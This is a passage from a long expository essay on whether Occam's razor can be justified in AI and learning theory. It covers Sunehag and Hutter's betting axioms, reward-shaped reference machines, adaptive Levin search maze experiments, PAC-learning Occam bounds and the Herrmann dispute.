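- It accepts any bet that can't lose, and never rejects a bet that is certain to win.

Suppose there are only two possible programs, A and B. One bet pays 2 if A is true and costs 3 if B is true. Another bet costs 3 if A is true and pays 2 if B is true. If an agent accepts each bet, the second rule says it must also accept both together, but then it loses 1 whichever program is true. So no agent that follows the rules can accept both bets.

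We can see why the rules lead to probabilities by drawing each bet as a point on a graph, with the reward under A on the horizontal axis and the reward under B on the vertical axis. The acceptable bets form a wedge with its tip at the origin, because sums and positive multiples of acceptable bets are also acceptable. The rejectable bets form the same wedge rotated 180 degrees. Together the wedges cover the whole graph, because every bet is acceptable, rejectable or both. They can overlap only along their edges, because any larger overlap would commit the agent to accepting every bet, including guaranteed losses. So each wedge is half of the graph, and a straight line through the origin separates them.

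The slope of this line gives the agent's probabilities. Suppose the line passes through the bet that gains 1 under A and loses 3 under B. The agent then behaves as if A had probability 3/4 and B had probability 1/4, because these probabilities make the expected gain equal the expected loss (3/4 × 1 = 1/4 × 3). It accepts every bet with positive expected reward under these probabilities and rejects every bet with negative expected reward. With infinitely many programs, the line becomes a hyperplane, and the Hahn–Banach theorem from functional analysis shows that it exists. To choose between two guesses, the agent treats the difference between their rewards as a bet, so it picks the guess with the higher expected reward.

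The theorem shows that some probabilities fit the agent's choices, but it doesn't determine which. An agent that gives A a probability of 1/4 and B a probability of 3/4 follows the rules just as well, even if A has a 10-bit program and B has a million-bit one. It could even give B a probability of 1 and never learn anything. In a companion paper, *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Sunehag and Hutter prove a version of the self-optimising theorem for rational agents, but they have to assume separately that every environment has a positive weight.

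The argument also requires the agent to have an opinion on *every* bet. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent with a single task may not need probabilities at all. To choose between two pizza companies that charge the same for equally good pizza, we only need to judge which is more likely to deliver on time, not how much more likely. So maximising one reward doesn't force an agent to have numerical probabilities, let alone probabilities that favour short programs.

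Sunehag and Hutter also assume that, when the programs are listed in some order, the reward for any given guess shrinks towards zero as the true program gets further down the list. This does not favour simple programs, because rewards that shrink towards zero in one order do so in every order, including one that starts with very long programs. The assumption excludes agents that judge a bet by its average reward over the infinite list, an average that the rewards under any finite number of programs do not affect. The probabilities must then have a finite sum, which again gives only the very weak razor from arithmetic.

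The companion paper also shows that the same choice can fit different probabilities if we measure reward differently. In the earlier example of two levers, environment A had 8 times the weight of B, and the best possible rewards were 1 in A and 5 in B. The left lever scored 8 and the right lever 5. We get the same scores if we measure reward as a fraction of the best possible reward and change the weights from 8:1 to 8:5. The two descriptions can stop being equivalent after the agent learns more, but we can't tell from its first choice which is right.

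### How indifference brings in length

Consistent betting does not determine the probabilities, so Sunehag and Hutter use indifference to set them. If an event has two outcomes with rewards R₁ and R₂, an indifferent agent accepts the bet whenever R₁ + R₂ is positive, which gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. For more than two outcomes, they encode the outcomes and apply indifference to each letter of the code in turn.

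In their example, a closed box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. One code first separates fruit from vegetables, then apples from oranges. Another uses a three-letter alphabet and gives each item its own letter.

| Item | Binary codeword | Probability | Letter in the other code | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 0 | 1/2 | C | 1/3 |
| Apple | 10 | 1/4 | A | 1/3 |
| Orange | 11 | 1/4 | O | 1/3 |

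The choice of code can change which bets an agent accepts. Suppose a bet pays $3 if the box contains a carrot and costs $2 if it doesn't. An agent using the binary code expects to gain 50 cents, so it accepts the bet. An agent using the other code expects to lose 33 cents, so it rejects the bet. Both agents are rational and indifferent, and they know the same things about the box.

Each binary letter halves the probability, so a codeword of ℓ bits has a probability of 2^−ℓ. The carrot has the highest probability because its codeword is the shortest, which results from the designer's choice to separate fruit from vegetables first. If the code had first separated apples from everything else, the apple would have a probability of 1/2.

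The same calculation gives the Solomonoff prior when the codewords are programs on a universal machine. If we count only the shortest program for each string, we get 2^−K, which Sunehag and Hutter treat as equivalent to the Solomonoff prior up to a constant factor.

The preference for short programs therefore enters by definition, when we apply indifference to the bits of a program. Requiring the agent to treat programs of equal length alike would not fix the weights at 2^−ℓ, because weights of 4^−ℓ also meet that requirement. Solomonoff appealed to indifference, arguing that we have no reason to prefer one input of a given length to another. But the same collection of priors can come from a biased coin, which doesn't make all inputs of a given length equally likely. For this reason, Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, regards the link with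 indifference as an artefact of how we choose to define the prior.

### Universal codes

Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that their method allows a very wide choice of codes, so they restrict it to universal codes, whose codewords are programs for a universal machine. A universal code may give an outcome a lower probability than another computable code does, but the length of an interpreter for the other code limits how much lower, as in the invariance theorem. If the interpreter is 10 bits long, an outcome with probability 1/2 in the other code has probability at least 1/2,048 in the universal one.

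This guarantee is too weak to settle most bets. If two universal codes have 10-bit interpreters for each other, the guarantee still allows one to give the carrot a probability of 99.9% and the other to give it 0.1%. An agent using the first code would accept almost any bet on the carrot, while an agent using the second would reject almost all of them.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that researchers in algorithmic information theory consider the choice of machine largely insignificant, because they prove theorems that hold for every universal machine and state probabilities only up to a constant factor. That is reasonable for theorems about very long sequences. But the choice can still affect bets, because the factor can differ from one outcome to another, within limits that depend on the machines, and then it doesn't cancel out of the odds.

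Universality doesn't single out one set of weights, either. Hutter argued that the weights 2^−K are the best choice because they are at least a positive constant times any other semicomputable weights. Sterkenburg proves that every universal mixture can be rewritten with weights that have this property, and concludes that the property gives no reason to prefer one universal mixture to another.

Sunehag and Hutter treat the reference machine as part of the task and don't claim to derive it. They say that their agent is unbiased only "in a certain sense that depends on our reference machine". They later proposed letting reward influence the choice of language.

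### Is indifference a rational demand?

Indifference would be a stronger premise if rationality required it. Williamson (2018) argues that it does, because an agent that wants to minimize its worst-case expected inaccuracy should give the alternatives equal probabilities. With log loss, probabilities of 1/3 for the apple, orange and carrot limit the loss to 1.58 bits, whereas the binary code's probabilities lead to a loss of 2 bits if the box contains a piece of fruit.

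So if the alternatives are the three items, this argument favours 1/3 each and counts against the code that weights by length. If the alternatives are "fruit" and "vegetable", it favours 1/2 each. The argument doesn't determine which list of alternatives to use. Williamson also recognises that such arguments conflict with evidentialism, the view that beliefs are rational only if they fit the evidence.

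The worst-case argument is even less help with sequences. It favours equal probabilities for all sequences of a given length over Solomonoff's prior, but an agent with those probabilities can't learn from the bits it has seen. *Learning is a Risky Business* (Myrvold, 2017) raises this objection to a similar defence of indifference by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. Myrvold argues that if learning should be possible, we have grounds to reject the extreme caution behind that defence. Sunehag and Hutter's agent can learn because it is indifferent about the bits of the *program*, not the bits of the data. The worst-case argument gives no reason to prefer indifference about program bits to indifference about data bits, or the reverse.

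A weaker defence is that it is natural to ask for indifference even if rationality doesn't require it. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) calls indifference a natural consistency condition if probabilities are to measure how far evidence supports a claim, but leaves it out of the required rules of inductive logic.

Indifference also depends on how we describe the alternatives, even for a single quantity. *Typical Worlds* (2019) uses Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes. Suppose the sides can be up to 2 cm long. If we are indifferent about length, a cube has a 1/2 chance of having sides of at most 1 cm. If we are indifferent about volume, which can be up to 8 cubic centimetres, the chance is 1/8.

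Rathmanner and Hutter give a similar example of drawing 1,000 balls with replacement from an urn of black and white balls. If we treat every number of black balls drawn as equally likely, the probability of drawing exactly 500 is about 0.1%. If we instead treat every sequence of colours as equally likely, the probability rises to about 2.5%, because so many sequences contain 500 black balls. The same change lowers the probability of drawing only black balls from about 0.1% to 2^−1,000.

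Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) criticises indifference for this kind of dependence. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the universal prior largely avoids it. If we redescribe a hypothesis by a simple rule, such as taking a square root, adding a short translation program to the old program gives one for the new description. If the translation takes 10 bits, K rises by at most about 10 bits, so the prior weight falls by a factor of at most about 1,000. This is an advantage over ordinary indifference, which can change a probability from 0.1% to 2^−1,000. But the guarantee again holds only up to a constant factor, and it assumes a machine on which the translation is short.

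Sunehag and Hutter's principles give no reason to think that rationality requires any particular reference machine. One could argue that the machine still removes the ambiguity, because it specifies exactly which alternatives to treat equally. *Against Self-Location* (2024) answers a similar defence of a different indifference principle. It argues that specifying a way to divide up the possibilities is no advantage unless we have a reason to think that rationality requires that particular way.

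### Updating, and a possible sure loss

Time consistency determines how the agent revises its beliefs. Suppose its best guess for the next three bits is 010, and the next bit is 0. It must then guess 10 for the remaining two bits, as long as the rewards for the strings that are still possible haven't changed. Because this must hold for every reward structure, the agent can't change the odds between strings that the data haven't ruled out, whether or not those odds favoured short programs.

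An agent that follows the rules for bets should never accept a certain loss. But using the Solomonoff prior's values directly as betting prices can lead to one, because the values for the two possible next bits may add up to less than the value for the string so far. Suppose the prior gives 0.50 to sequences that start with x, 0.30 to x followed by 0, and 0.15 to x followed by 1. The agent buys a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the sequence starts with x. It sells similar tickets on the two continuations for 30 and 15 cents. If the sequence starts with x and continues, the agent receives $1 and pays out $1. If it doesn't start with x, none of the tickets pays. Either way, the agent loses 5 cents.

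Neth considers this a serious problem for a Bayesian unless we repair the prior. One repair is to treat the end of the sequence as a third outcome and give it the missing 0.05. Another is to rescale the values so that they add up. Neth notes that there are different ways to rescale them, which may introduce another arbitrary choice.

### From guesses to policies

To get AIXI, Sunehag and Hutter replace guesses with policies and sequences with computable environments. A bet now lists the total reward a policy would earn in each environment. The rules for accepting bets again imply that the agent has probabilities and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. AIXI uses weights of 2^−K and updates them by discarding environments that don't fit its history.

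The assumption about shrinking rewards is more restrictive here, because it means that less and less is at stake in environments further down the list. If rewards merely have an upper limit, the companion paper must also assume that the agent's decision about an infinite bet matches its decision about the same bet cut off after enough outcomes. Without this condition, ordinary probabilities might not explain the agent's choices.

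The four principles don't prevent the failures that Leike and Hutter found. Their dogmatic machine is universal, so we can use it as the reference machine and apply indifference to the bits of its programs. The resulting agent satisfies all four principles and may still pull the left lever forever.

The rationality rules also forbid one of the remedies for too little exploration, which is to act at random in a small share of cycles. An agent that does this sometimes takes an action it expects to be worse, which amounts to rejecting a bet it should accept. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) makes this objection to axioms that Sunehag and Hutter published in 2015, under which many commonly used learning algorithms are irrational. AIQI's guarantee depends on this random exploration.

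## Choosing a language in which rewarding programs are short

Sunehag and Hutter's four principles left the choice of reference machine open. Three years later, in *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World* (2014), they proposed using reward to choose it. A change of machine can reverse which of two programs is shorter, so Occam's razor, usually treated as a claim about the world, cannot hold on every machine. Sunehag and Hutter therefore treat the razor as an instruction to find a machine on which rewarding programs are short.

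### How reward sets the lengths

In the basic version of the proposal, a program p is a policy, and its return R(p) is the reward it earns when we run it. If speed or memory matters to the task, wasteful programs earn less, so R already takes these costs into account. As before, a machine U gives p the probability 2^−ℓ(p). If we pick programs at random with these probabilities, our average return is

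Σ 2^−ℓ(p) · R(p)

and the aim is to find a machine that makes this sum large. Write ℓ′(p) for the length of the same program on some other machine, U′. Sunehag and Hutter switch to U′ if

Σ 2^−ℓ(p) · R(p) · ℓ′(p) < Σ 2^−ℓ(p) · R(p) · ℓ(p)

Both sides add up program lengths, weighting each program by its contribution to the average return on the old machine. So we switch if the programs that produce the reward are, on the whole, shorter on the new machine. We can check this without running anything on the new machine, because we need only the programs' lengths there.

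The table gives an invented example with four programs.

| Program | Return | Length on the old machine | Length on the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| B | 0.4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| C | 0.2 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| D | 0.2 | 2 bits | 3 bits |

On the old machine, each program has probability 1/4 and the average return is 0.40. The weighted average length is 2 bits on the old machine and 1.75 bits on the new one, so we switch, and the average return rises to 0.55. A machine with lengths of 3, 3, 2 and 1 bits would fail the test because its weighted average length is about 2.6 bits. Its average return would be 0.30.

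The test works because a program that becomes s bits shorter becomes 2^s times as probable, so the average return grows by a factor equal to the weighted average of 2^s. By Jensen's inequality, this factor is at least 2 raised to the *average* saving. In the example, the average saving is 0.25 bits, which guarantees a rise of at least 19%, and the actual rise is 37.5%. The proof requires nonnegative returns, but it holds regardless of which programs were short to begin with.

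The best new machine by this test makes each program's probability proportional to its old probability times its return, as the new lengths in the table do. Another round would give A a probability of about 73% and raise the average return to 0.67. Further rounds would bring A's probability closer to 1. Sunehag and Hutter contrast this with Richard Herrnstein's finding that animals tend to choose each action roughly in proportion to how often it has been rewarded, instead of settling on the best one. They suggest that the animals' habit may suit a changing world.

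### Where the programs come from

Nobody can compute these sums exactly, so we have to estimate them from a sample of programs. The guarantee then no longer strictly holds, since a machine can look better on the sample and be worse overall. Sunehag and Hutter call drawing the sample by coin flips "typically a practical disaster" unless many short random strings are already reasonable programs on the machine. In most programming languages, random text doesn't do anything useful. They would also add programs that people have written to the sample.

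We can then change the machine by turning useful routines into single instructions. Multiplying matrices, for example, may take many lines of code, but it takes only one word once the language includes it. Sunehag and Hutter think that programmers already do this when they build libraries, and that scientists do it when they invent terms that let them describe complex phenomena briefly. Their paper reports no experiments.

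The method has one clear advantage over AIXI. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI may pull the left lever forever because it expects disaster if it stops. With this method, we would sometimes draw a program that pulls the right lever, run it and record the reward it received. But this relies on the paper's simplifying assumption that every program starts from the same situation. That assumption fails in Hutter's HeavenHell example, where the first program we ran could put us in hell and no later program could get us out.

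### A search that learns its own code

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes an earlier system that puts such learning into practice. It starts from Levin search, which looks for a program that solves a given problem. The search runs in phases and doubles the time budget in each one. In each phase, it skips programs whose probability is still too low and gives each of the others time in proportion to its probability. Short, fast programs therefore get their turn early.

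Adaptive Levin search changes the instruction probabilities after each success, whereas ordinary Levin search keeps them fixed. For each position in the successful program, the adaptive version raises the probability P of the instruction used there to P + γ(1 − P), where γ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. It multiplies the probabilities of all the other instructions at that position by 1 − γ.

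Suppose there are eight instructions, each with probability 1/8. Each instruction then takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode, so a program of six instructions takes 18 bits. If γ is 3/7, one success raises the probability of each instruction in the program to 1/2. The same program now takes 1 bit per instruction, or 6 bits in total. Its probability has risen from 1 in 262,144 to 1 in 64, so Levin search reaches it twelve doublings earlier.

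At each position, the probability of each of the seven unused instructions falls from 1/8 to 1/14, so a six-instruction program that differs from the successful one at every position now takes about 23 bits to encode instead of 18. The search will be slower if the next problem needs a program like that.

### What the maze experiments found

Schmidhuber and colleagues first tested ordinary Levin search, without any learning, on a maze with 952 open squares. The agent could sense only whether the way ahead was blocked and whether there was an opening to its left or right. Levin search found a shortest path of 127 steps after about 97 million steps of trial and error. The program it found was tiny. It made the agent walk to the fifth opening on the left and turn left, six times in all. Random search and two versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, had not solved the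 maze after a billion steps. But when Q-learning was given the agent's exact position, it needed only about 700,000 steps.

Levin search did well because the maze had a short solution in the language the researchers gave the search. That language had nine instructions, eight of which had the form "walk forward until there is an opening on the left, then turn left". In a language without such instructions, the solution would have been longer and the search slower.

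The second experiment tested learning in a smaller maze with seven goals, numbered roughly in order of difficulty. The agent had to find the first four goals repeatedly, then the first five, then six, then all seven. One version reset to equal probabilities whenever the set of goals grew, and another kept what it had learned. The researchers also ran both versions with a rule for undoing harmful changes. The table shows how many thousands of steps each version, at its best learning rate, needed when it first faced each set.

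| Version | 4 goals | 5 goals | 6 goals | 7 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search without learning | 8.7 | 1,024 | 10,530 | 27,820 |
| Adaptive, starts afresh with each set | 12.9 | 382 | 553 | 650 |
| The same, with undoing | 12.2 | 237 | 331 | 405 |
| Adaptive, keeps what it learned | 13.0 | 487 | 192 | 289 |
| The same, with undoing | 11.5 | 345 | 85 | 230 |

By the last set, the best version was about 120 times faster than Levin search without learning, although it had also practised for thirty rounds on the smaller sets. But learning slowed the search on the four easy goals. On the set of five, the versions that kept their old probabilities did worse than those that started afresh, because they had become too specialised in the first four goals.

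The undoing rule keeps a change only if the agent has earned reward faster since that change than since the previous change still in force. By the end of the experiment, the version that kept its learned probabilities had 996 changes in force without the rule and 63 with it. The rule also made the system less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, high learning rates made this version fail on many goals.

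One of the harmful changes came from learning from the simplest solution to a problem. The shortest program for the fifth goal ended with "walk until blocked, turn right", while a slightly more complex one ended with a jump back to an earlier instruction. The sixth goal also needed a jump. Learning from the shortest program made the sixth goal harder to find until the system undid the change, whereas learning from the more complex one would have made it easier to find. So even in a language that reward had shaped, the simplest program that solved the current problem was not the best one to learn from.

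### Different goals, different languages

If reward determines which programs are short, agents that want different things will have different languages, even if they agree on every fact about the world, including what each program does. If a second agent's returns from A, B, C and D were 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the same method would give the programs lengths of 3, 3, 2 and 1 bits. D would then be two bits shorter than A, whereas A is two bits shorter than D in the first agent's language.

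In *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, Goertzel (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from the problem of defining simplicity. Whether we measure a program by its length, its running time or some combination of the two, we still have to choose a machine. We can't just choose the simplest measure, because we would need a measure of simplicity to identify it. Goertzel calls this the "Razor regress". Appealing to physics, for instance by counting the energy a computation uses, doesn't help if we chose our physical theories for their simplicity.

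Goertzel proposes starting from the agent instead. In his "Meta-Razor", he advises an intelligent system to model the world so that Occam's razor works for *some* measure of simplicity that the system can understand. Whether this is good advice depends on the system's goals, since the system has to judge that such a model will help it achieve them. He calls some combinations of system, environment and goals more "Occam-friendly" than others.

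Goertzel cites Hutter's results on AIXI as evidence that the advice can be good, but these results assume enormous computing power and a very long time to learn. They are also weaker support than he suggests, because most of them hold for any positive weights. His other example is human beings, who have come to describe the world with simple physical theories despite limited time and resources. This shows that a limited agent can use a measure of simplicity successfully, but not which measure another agent should use. Goertzel accepts that the Meta-Razor is weaker than Occam's razor for this reason. Different systems may adopt different measures and rank the same hypotheses in ways we can't compare.

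### Does this justify the razor?

In Sunehag and Hutter's proposal, simplicity follows from reward. Their proof starts from the pursuit of reward, without assuming that the world is simple, and leads to a machine on which rewarding programs tend to be short. But the programs are short because they were rewarding, so even a program with a million instructions would be given a short code if it were rewarding enough.

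The proof also doesn't need length. We could replace "length" with "minus the logarithm of the probability", and the proof would then show that we earn more on average if we choose rewarding programs more often. Since any set of probabilities corresponds to some code, we can always describe this result as a preference for short programs. To that extent the razor is true by construction, as the phrase "forcing Occam on the world" suggests.

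The proposed razor is for choosing policies, whereas Occam's razor is for choosing hypotheses. In one version of the proposal, the new machine encodes each policy together with a possible outcome, to represent plausibility and desirability in the same way. The best length for such a pair depends on the outcome's probability multiplied by its return. Suppose a policy has a 90% chance of earning 0.1 and a 10% chance of earning 0.9. Both products are 0.09, so the two outcomes get the same length even though one is nine times as likely as the other. An agent that used these lengths to judge what is true would be thinking wishfully. Sunehag and Hutter avoid this by judging how likely outcomes are with a separate, fixed machine, which they still have to choose, or by observing the real world.

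A language fitted to old tasks may also make the solutions to *new* tasks short, but this isn't true by construction and can fail. In the maze it held for the sets of six and seven goals, but starting afresh worked better on the set of five. Schmidhuber and colleagues point out that it would fail for almost all possible sequences of problems, because their solutions have nothing in common. They expect it to succeed often in practice because our universe is "highly atypical and regular". So the learned language helps with new tasks only if they share some structure with the old ones, and pursuing reward can't guarantee that.

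The learner also needs a language to start with. In *Towards Practical Universal Search*, Schaul and Schmidhuber made a method like Levin search usable by giving short codes to a few powerful instructions they had chosen for the task. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a system that reuses its solutions to earlier problems, but someone still has to supply its initial probability distribution. Reward can shorten a program only after the learner has found it. If the only rewarding program takes 100 bits in the starting language, a learner that draws programs at random will need about 2^100 attempts to find it, unless easier tasks have already shortened the codes for some of its parts.

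## Learning theory: why short hypotheses need fewer examples

Learning theorists ask how far we can trust a program that fits all of a learner's data when it is applied to new data. In 1987 Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth published a theorem about this under the title "Occam's Razor". They concluded that the razor yields hypotheses that "with high probability will be predictive of future observations" (quoted in Sterkenburg 2023, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*). Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, present the theorem as a formal justification of the principle in a restricted setting. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, thinks it comes closer to a mathematical justification than one might have thought possible, at least if "simple" means "short".

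### Counting the bad rules

The theorem belongs to probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel with the same title, uses the example of an underwater camera that photographs whatever swims past. We want a rule for identifying which photographs show a seabass, so we label a sample by hand and have a learner find a rule that fits it.

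The basic version of the theorem makes three assumptions. All the photographs, including future ones, come independently from one source whose probabilities never change. We choose the list of possible rules before we see any data. The correct rule is on the list, and our labels agree with it.

The error of a rule is the probability that it mislabels a new photograph from the same source. We pick a tolerable error ε and a tolerable probability of failure δ. The learner should have probability at least 1 − δ ("probably") of returning a rule with error at most ε ("approximately correct").

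Kanade (2017), in *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor*, gives a short proof. Call a rule bad if its error is more than ε. A bad rule labels each photograph correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so its chance of fitting m independent photographs is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If there are N rules on the list, at most N are bad, and the chance that at least one bad rule fits can't exceed the sum of their separate chances:

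P(some bad rule fits all m examples) ≤ N · e^(−εm)

The right side is at most δ if

m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln N + ln(1/δ))

With that many examples, the learner can return any rule that fits.

The number of examples needed depends on program length through N, the number of possible rules. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) strings of at most n bits, so at most that many rules have programs of that length. If ε and δ are both 0.05, then for rules of up to 20 bits, N is about 2.1 million and we need about 350 examples. For rules of up to 100 bits, we need about 1,460. Each extra bit doubles N and adds about 14 examples. A single bad rule has at most a 1 in 63 million chance of fitting 350 random examples, so the chance that any of two million bad rules fits them all is at most about 3%.

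The bound also explains why memorising doesn't count as learning. Kanade describes a program that stores every labelled example and answers 0 to anything else. It always fits the examples, but storing 1,000 arbitrary labels takes at least 1,000 bits, and the guarantee for 1,000 examples covers only rules of up to 66 bits.

### The number of rules, not their length

The proof uses only the number of rules on the list, so 350 examples would still be enough for a list of 2^21 rules of a million bits each.

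| Rules on the list | N | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| All rules of up to 20 bits | 2^21 | About 350 |
| All rules of up to 100 bits | 2^101 | About 1,460 |
| 2^21 rules of a million bits each | 2^21 | About 350 |
| Ten rules of a million bits each | 10 | About 106 |

Sterkenburg reports that Judea Pearl worked out similar guarantees for short hypotheses in 1978, nine years before the theorem appeared, and remarked that any other set of the same size would have given identical results. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) adds that the theorem does not address the case the razor is meant for, in which a set of complex hypotheses and a set of simple ones fit the data equally well.

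In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi numbers all possible rules in order and keeps only those whose serial number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 125 examples there are 30 such rules, and the chance that any rule among them with an error of 5% or more fits all the examples is just under 5%. Yet only two of the 30 are short if we number the rules from the shortest up. The rule for m = 5 is about 7,000 bits long, and the rule for m = 7 about 2.3 million. Shalizi concludes that short rules do well in the theorem because they are scarce, and that any other scarce kind of rule would do as well.

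Ming Li, co-author of the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, replies to arguments of this kind in a mailing-list thread, *Occam's razor justification, missing page number* (2024). He argues that if we favour only a few "complex" hypotheses, their Kolmogorov complexity must be low after all, because there are so few of them. This works against Shalizi's list, since "the rule with serial number 7^(7^7)" is a very short description of a rule with 2.3 million bits. But the reply works only when the list itself has a short description. If we generate ten million-bit rules by flipping coins, each will almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, and 106 examples are still enough. We could give these rules short descriptions by building the list into the reference machine, but we can do that for any list.

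The same proof works without a limit on length. Give each rule a weight w, so that the weights sum to at most 1, and allow each bad rule a chance of at most w · δ of fitting the sample. These chances still sum to at most δ, and a rule of weight w needs

m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ))

examples. With weights of 2^−length, a 20-bit rule needs about 340. If we give half of the total weight to one rule of a million bits, that rule needs only 74. As with Solomonoff's predictor, the cost depends on the logarithm of the weight, and any weights will do.

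We must choose the weights before we see the data. Otherwise we could invent a language that gives the memorised table a one-bit name and "prove" that the table will predict well. Sterkenburg cites a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, who first describe such a bound as a formal justification of Occam's razor and then concede that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

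### Herrmann's Anti-Occam algorithms

A guarantee about rules that fit the data is useless if no rule on the list fits, which would almost certainly happen with ten rules chosen by coin flips. The dispute between the philosopher Daniel Herrmann and his critics is largely about the condition that some rule on the list fits.

The 1987 theorem is about Occam algorithms. For some kinds of rule, finding the shortest one that fits the data is NP-hard, which means that no fast method is known and there probably isn't one. An Occam algorithm therefore only has to find a fairly short rule quickly. If the correct rule has ℓ bits and there are m examples, the algorithm may return any rule that fits and has at most ℓ^c · m^α bits, where c is at least 1 and α is less than 1, so the limit grows more slowly than the number of examples. If ℓ is 10, c is 1 and α is 1/2, for example, the limit is 10√m bits,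 and the counting argument guarantees an error of at most 0.05 from about 19,400 examples on.

Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, proves a parallel theorem for an "Anti-Occam" algorithm. An Occam algorithm chooses from a certain number of the simplest rules, while Herrmann's chooses from the same number of the most *complex* rules for inputs of a given size. The number of examples needed depends on the number of rules, so it is the same for both. If the first theorem justified preferring simple hypotheses, the second would justify preferring complex ones.

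Neither algorithm is useful unless its list contains a rule close to the correct one. Herrmann argues that the theorem relies here on an unstated assumption that the rules in the class resemble one another closely enough for the algorithm to find a good approximation. He thinks the result depends mostly on this assumption.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that he left out part of the definition. The limit ℓ^c · m^α is never lower than ℓ, so the correct rule is always on an Occam algorithm's list and no assumption about resemblance is needed. An Anti-Occam list leaves out the correct rule whenever that rule is simple. To guarantee including it, the list would have to run from the most complex rules down to the correct one, and so contain almost every rule. For inputs of 20 bits, there are 2^(2^20) yes-or-no rules, and the counting argument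 would then require about 14.5 million examples, although only about a million different inputs exist.

They also make a weaker objection, that "the most complex rules" may not exist because a language can have infinitely many programs of increasing length for the same rule. Shalizi has since commented that Herrmann's algorithms seem well defined to him once we fix a way of representing the rules, and that Occam algorithms also depend on the representation.

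So the reply removes the assumption about resemblance and shows that the two kinds of algorithm aren't interchangeable. It also shows a practical advantage of length. Someone who knows nothing about the correct rule can start with the shortest rules and raise the length limit until the list includes it, but can't start with the longest. Other measures share this advantage. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that in principle any whole-number measure with a lowest value could replace length, so the number of letters in a rule's Latin translation might work too.

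The reply does not answer the objection about counting, which Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept. A list of long rules is just as good as a list of short ones if we have reason to think that the correct rule is on it. They conclude that Occam algorithms are useful when we know little about a problem, but that these algorithms give no reason to believe simpler hypotheses. They suspect that the 1987 paper was never meant to give such a reason, and describe its remarks about the razor as "decorative prose".

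Herrmann also complained that the theorem shows that Occam algorithms learn, but not that whatever can be learned has an Occam algorithm. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had proved a partial converse in 1990. It covers classes in which adding a finite list of exceptions to a rule always gives another rule in the class. If some fast algorithm can learn such a class, an Occam algorithm can too. This answers the complaint for those classes, but as Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out, it doesn't show that the Occam algorithm is any better than the original algorithm.

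### Simple classes instead of simple hypotheses

Sterkenburg thinks that learning theory justifies a kind of razor for whole classes of hypotheses. He measures the simplicity of a class by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "it is a seabass if it is longer than t", one for each t, but none of them can label a fish "yes" and a longer fish "no". The class can therefore label one fish in every way but not two, so its VC dimension is 1.

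A central theorem of the field is that a learner can have a PAC guarantee for every possible source if and only if its hypothesis class has a finite VC dimension. The lower the dimension, the fewer examples the learner needs. So if we want reliable accuracy, we must restrict ourselves to a class that is simple in this sense, whether or not the world is simple.

Low VC dimension is an unusual sense of "simple", though. The curves sin(αx) have short formulas with a single adjustable number, yet the class has infinite VC dimension, because there are arbitrarily large samples for which α can be chosen to match any labels. A class of ten very long rules has a VC dimension of at most 3. The result also limits only how much worse the learner does than the best rule in its class, so a class with a single rule has a VC dimension of 0 and the best guarantee, even if that rule is wrong about every fish.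 Sterkenburg therefore treats what we already know about the problem as a check on how simple the class should be.

### From accuracy to reward

If a learner earns 1 for each correct label and 0 for each mistake, an error of at most 0.05 means an average reward of at least 0.95. For such a learner, the counting theorem derives high reward from choosing among few hypotheses, provided the correct one is among them. The theorem also assumes that future examples come from the same source as the sample. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't need this assumption, since its bound holds on every sequence.

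An agent's own actions can break the assumption. Suppose wardens use the seabass rule to operate a gate that lets only seabass upstream. The mix of fish in front of the camera may then change, and the 5% limit applied only to the old mix. Similarly, an agent that has pulled only the left lever, 350 times, has no examples of what the right lever does, so the theorem gives it no guarantee about the right lever, however short its hypothesis.

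A hypothesis with low error may also be of little use to an agent. In Hutter's lock with 1,024 combinations, a hypothesis that names the wrong combination is wrong about only two, the one it names and the one that works. If combinations are drawn at random, its error is about 0.2%, well below the 5% we asked for, so the learner meets that standard before seeing any examples. An agent that acted on this hypothesis would enter the wrong combination every time and get no reward.

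## Weakness instead of simplicity: Bennett's case that the link is a correlation

Learning theory gives no reason to prefer the shorter of two hypotheses if both were under consideration from the start and fit the data. Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, argues that we should prefer the one that rules out less, which he calls the weaker one. In his view, short hypotheses often succeed only because they tend to be weak, so simplicity is merely correlated with success.

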